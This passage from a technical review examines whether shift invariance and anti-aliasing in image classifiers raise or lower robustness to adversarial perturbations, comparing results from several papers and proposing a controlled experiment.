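Invariance does not force the margin to shrink if the classifier can be nonlinear. For example, one nonlinear rule adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and labels the image "white" if the total is positive. It is exactly shift-invariant and classifies both dots correctly in any position. The smallest change that brings the white dot's score to zero is to darken the dot by ½ and one other pixel by ½, an L2 change of 0.71 at any image size. A convolutional network could compute this rule with global max pooling. The tiny margin in the earlier example therefore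 comes from combining invariance with a plain average, which lets many imperceptible changes add up.

The original comparison also favours the unconstrained classifier because it solves an easier problem. If the dot moves by one pixel, that classifier's score is zero, so it cannot assign the image to a class.

### Experiments on real images

Singla and colleagues then compared networks with different degrees of shift invariance on standard datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in the format of MNIST, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The percentages are consistency under shifts, where they give it:

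| Dataset | Less invariant networks | More invariant networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected (16% to 21%) | One convolutional layer, stride 1 (invariant by design) |
| SVHN | Fully connected | ResNets |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected (29.2%), AlexNet (34.8%) | ResNets (above 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78.1%) | VGG, ResNet and others (above 85%) |
| ImageNet, with pretraining on a larger set | Vision transformers (78.1% and 83.5%) | ResNets (87.2% and 88.3%) |

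In every row, the less shift-invariant networks kept more of their accuracy under PGD, especially at larger perturbation limits. The paper plots robust accuracy as curves and does not list the values.

These architectures differ in many ways besides shift invariance. AlexNet is shallower than a ResNet and much less accurate on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues rule out one alternative explanation, batch normalisation, by noting that AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation. But AlexNet begins with a stride of 4 and a vision transformer with a stride of 14 or more, so both downsample abruptly at the first layer. If these comparisons counted as evidence against invariance, they would count equally as evidence that aliasing does no harm. Other differences between the architectures more likely explain the differences in robustness.

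The attack was also fairly weak. On the smaller datasets it was PGD with ten steps and one random start, and none of the comparisons used AutoAttack, so gradient masking could make some architectures look more robust than they are. The result for digits also does not always hold, since a fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one at small attack limits in the MNIST experiment of Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper.

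A better-controlled experiment varied the invariance within one design. Singla and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each 28 pixels wide, the full width of the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is equivalent to a fully connected one. Circular padding lets the filter slide, and global average pooling then combines its responses:

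| Padding in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

The more consistent networks were less robust under both L2 and L-infinity attacks. All eight networks have the same number of weights and none of them subsamples, so neither network size nor aliasing from subsampling can explain the trend. This is the paper's strongest experimental evidence. However, padding also increases the number of positions that the network averages, from one to more than 800. The loss of robustness could therefore come from either invariance or averaging, and the rule for the dots shows that one can occur without the other.

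### A case where the invariant network is more robust

Singla and colleagues also looked for the reason behind the effect, using artificial signals of 2,000 values. In one dataset, each class consisted of n random signals at right angles to one another. In the other, one class consisted of sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies and the other class of waves with even frequencies. The table shows the average L2 change needed to flip a label:

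| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant network was two to three times easier to fool on random signals, but two to three times harder to fool on waves. Shifting a random signal produces one unrelated to the original, so an invariant network has to handle far more variety than the training set contains. Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, both of which are already in the class.

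The waves also show that the linear theorem has little bearing on nonlinear networks. Every wave in the dataset averages to zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes, yet the convolutional network separated them with the largest distances in the table.

A third dataset, tested only on fully connected networks, gave each class a shared component of adjustable strength. Strengthening this component widened the margin without reducing the number of dimensions. With 200 signals per class, the distance needed to flip a label rose from 0.060 to 0.170, close to the 0.181 found with 50 signals. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that extra variety hurts robustness when it also narrows the margin. Whether invariance lowers robustness therefore depends on the data, and it is unclear which of the two artificial datasets photographs resemble more.

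### The trade-off between spatial and adversarial robustness

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) studies a broader trade-off that includes rotations as well as shifts. It begins with a statistical model in which each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with probability p, and shifts leave it in place. The label moves the mean of each weak feature only 2/√d away from zero, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The directions of these moves follow a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, which shifts move cyclically.

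Together, the weak features predict the label at least 97% of the time on unshifted inputs. But an attacker can reverse all of them by changing each by 4/√d, the limit in the supplement to *Can we have it all?*. By the theorem, a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − η under attack has an accuracy of at most ηp/(1 − p) on shifted inputs. For example, if p is 0.75, a classifier that is 75% accurate under attack can be at most 75% accurate on shifted inputs.

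A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches both figures, and it is perfectly invariant because shifts do not change that feature. The theorem therefore concerns accuracy on shifted inputs and does not show that invariance makes a classifier less robust.

Kamath and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with progressively larger random rotations and translations. As the network became more invariant, the share of its labels that stayed the same under a PGD attack fell. Networks with built-in rotation equivariance showed the same pattern. Conversely, adversarial training with larger perturbation limits made networks less invariant on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

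The figures for VGG16 show a complication. The attack is PGD at 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy on images rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Rotation first, then gradually harder rotations and attacks | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

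Adding rotations to PGD training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25, so accuracy under attack rose from 56% to 60% of clean accuracy. The network seems to have become worse at the task in general, and attacks were no more likely to change its correct answers. Raising the difficulty gradually recovered some of the loss on all three measures, so part of the trade-off comes from the training method.

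*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar difficulty with worst-case attacks of both kinds. Alternating between the two during training balanced robustness to each, but the best method did not match networks trained against only one kind, except on one type of combined attack.

More recent work on rotation has claimed the opposite effect. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built networks that are equivariant to rotation or scaling and trained them without adversarial perturbations. A fully equivariant ten-layer network kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Other variants did badly when corrupted CIFAR-10 images were attacked at the same limit. The ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy, one with an added rotation branch 13.6%, and one with both rotation and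 scale branches only 3.0%.

Their theory does not settle the question either. It proves that an equivariant network's gradient has the same length at every rotated copy of an image, but that length can still be large.

### Attacks on networks with different pooling layers

The question for anti-aliasing is whether the extra invariance it brings makes ordinary convolutional networks weaker. Saha and Gokhale (2024), in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*, tested this most directly. Their pooling layer, TIPS, splits a feature map into its possible subsampled grids, as polyphase sampling does, but outputs a weighted mixture of them instead of choosing one. A small network learns the weights. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained without shifted images:

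| Pooling | Accuracy | Consistency, circular shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| Blur pooling, five-wide | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Polyphase sampling | 94.0% | 100% |
| Polyphase sampling with five-wide blur | 94.4% | 100% |
| TIPS | 95.8% | 100% |

They then attacked ResNet-34s with different pooling layers, using FGSM and PGD under L2 and L-infinity limits. The networks with TIPS were the most robust, and better shift invariance generally went with better adversarial robustness, the reverse of what Singla and colleagues found. But clean accuracy also rises with consistency in the table, which could explain some of the correlation. TIPS also blends neighbouring pixels, so it acts partly as a blur. Like the other experiments on this question, theirs did not use AutoAttack.

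FLC pooling also raised both consistency and robustness. Grabinski and colleagues ran new tests on their FGSM-trained PreAct ResNet-18 with a gradient-free attack, limiting perturbations to 1/255. The attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 81.4% with FLC pooling and from 90.8% to 78.0% with ordinary downsampling. The ordinary version had suffered catastrophic overfitting, so this difference is weak evidence about invariance.

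There is no comparable evidence for the network in *Alias-Free Convnets*, whose guarantee covers shifts but not changes to pixel values.

These results are compatible with the padding experiment if invariance lowers robustness mostly at the low end of the consistency scale. The padding experiment covered consistencies from 18% to 98%, whereas anti-aliasing typically takes a network from about 90% to near 100%. An ordinary convolutional network may already have lost most of the robustness that it would lose by becoming fully shift invariant.

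### Two claims that can both be true

The argument for anti-aliasing as a defence is that removing aliased frequencies eliminates one way for perturbations to affect the network. Singla and colleagues claim that requiring shift invariance shrinks the margin. The two claims are compatible because they concern different perturbations.

A row of 1,024 pixels with a white or black dot shows both effects at once. Let one network keep the even pixels and add them up, and let another apply a [1, 2, 1] blur first:

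| | Subsampling only | Blur, then subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| White dot on an even pixel | Correct | Correct |
| White dot on an odd pixel | No answer | Correct |
| Alternating pattern that flips the answer | ±1/512 | None |
| Uniform change that flips the answer | 1/512 | 1/1,024 |

The last two rows assume a dot on an even pixel. The blur prevents the alternating pattern from aliasing, which makes the network immune to it. The blur also makes the network treat all positions alike, which halves the uniform change an attacker needs. A uniform change has a frequency of zero, so a low-pass filter cannot block it. Whether the second network is safer overall depends on which perturbations the attacker can use.

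Blur pooling and FLC pooling change aliasing and invariance together, so tests of them measure only the net effect. To separate the two, an experiment would have to vary them independently:

| | Aliases kept | Aliases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Output depends on position | Ordinary subsampling, position-weighted average | Ideal low-pass filter, position-weighted average |
| Output is shift-invariant | Polyphase sampling, plain average | Alias-free design, plain average |

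The position-weighted average would multiply the last feature map by fixed weights that vary across the image. If aliasing helps attackers, the networks in the right-hand column should be more robust, mainly against patterns above the Nyquist limit of a subsampling step. If invariance shrinks the margin, the networks in the bottom row should be less robust, even against smooth perturbations that cannot alias. The networks would need similar clean accuracy, and the attacks should include AutoAttack and versions of PGD restricted to high or low frequencies.

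The bottom-left network can be built with the polyphase sampling of Chaman and Dokmanić, because that method does not depend on removing aliases. Saha and Gokhale have already trained such networks with and without a blur, but they did not include the position-dependent networks in the top row. Repeating the bottom row with global max pooling would also test whether any loss of robustness comes from invariance itself or from averaging over positions.
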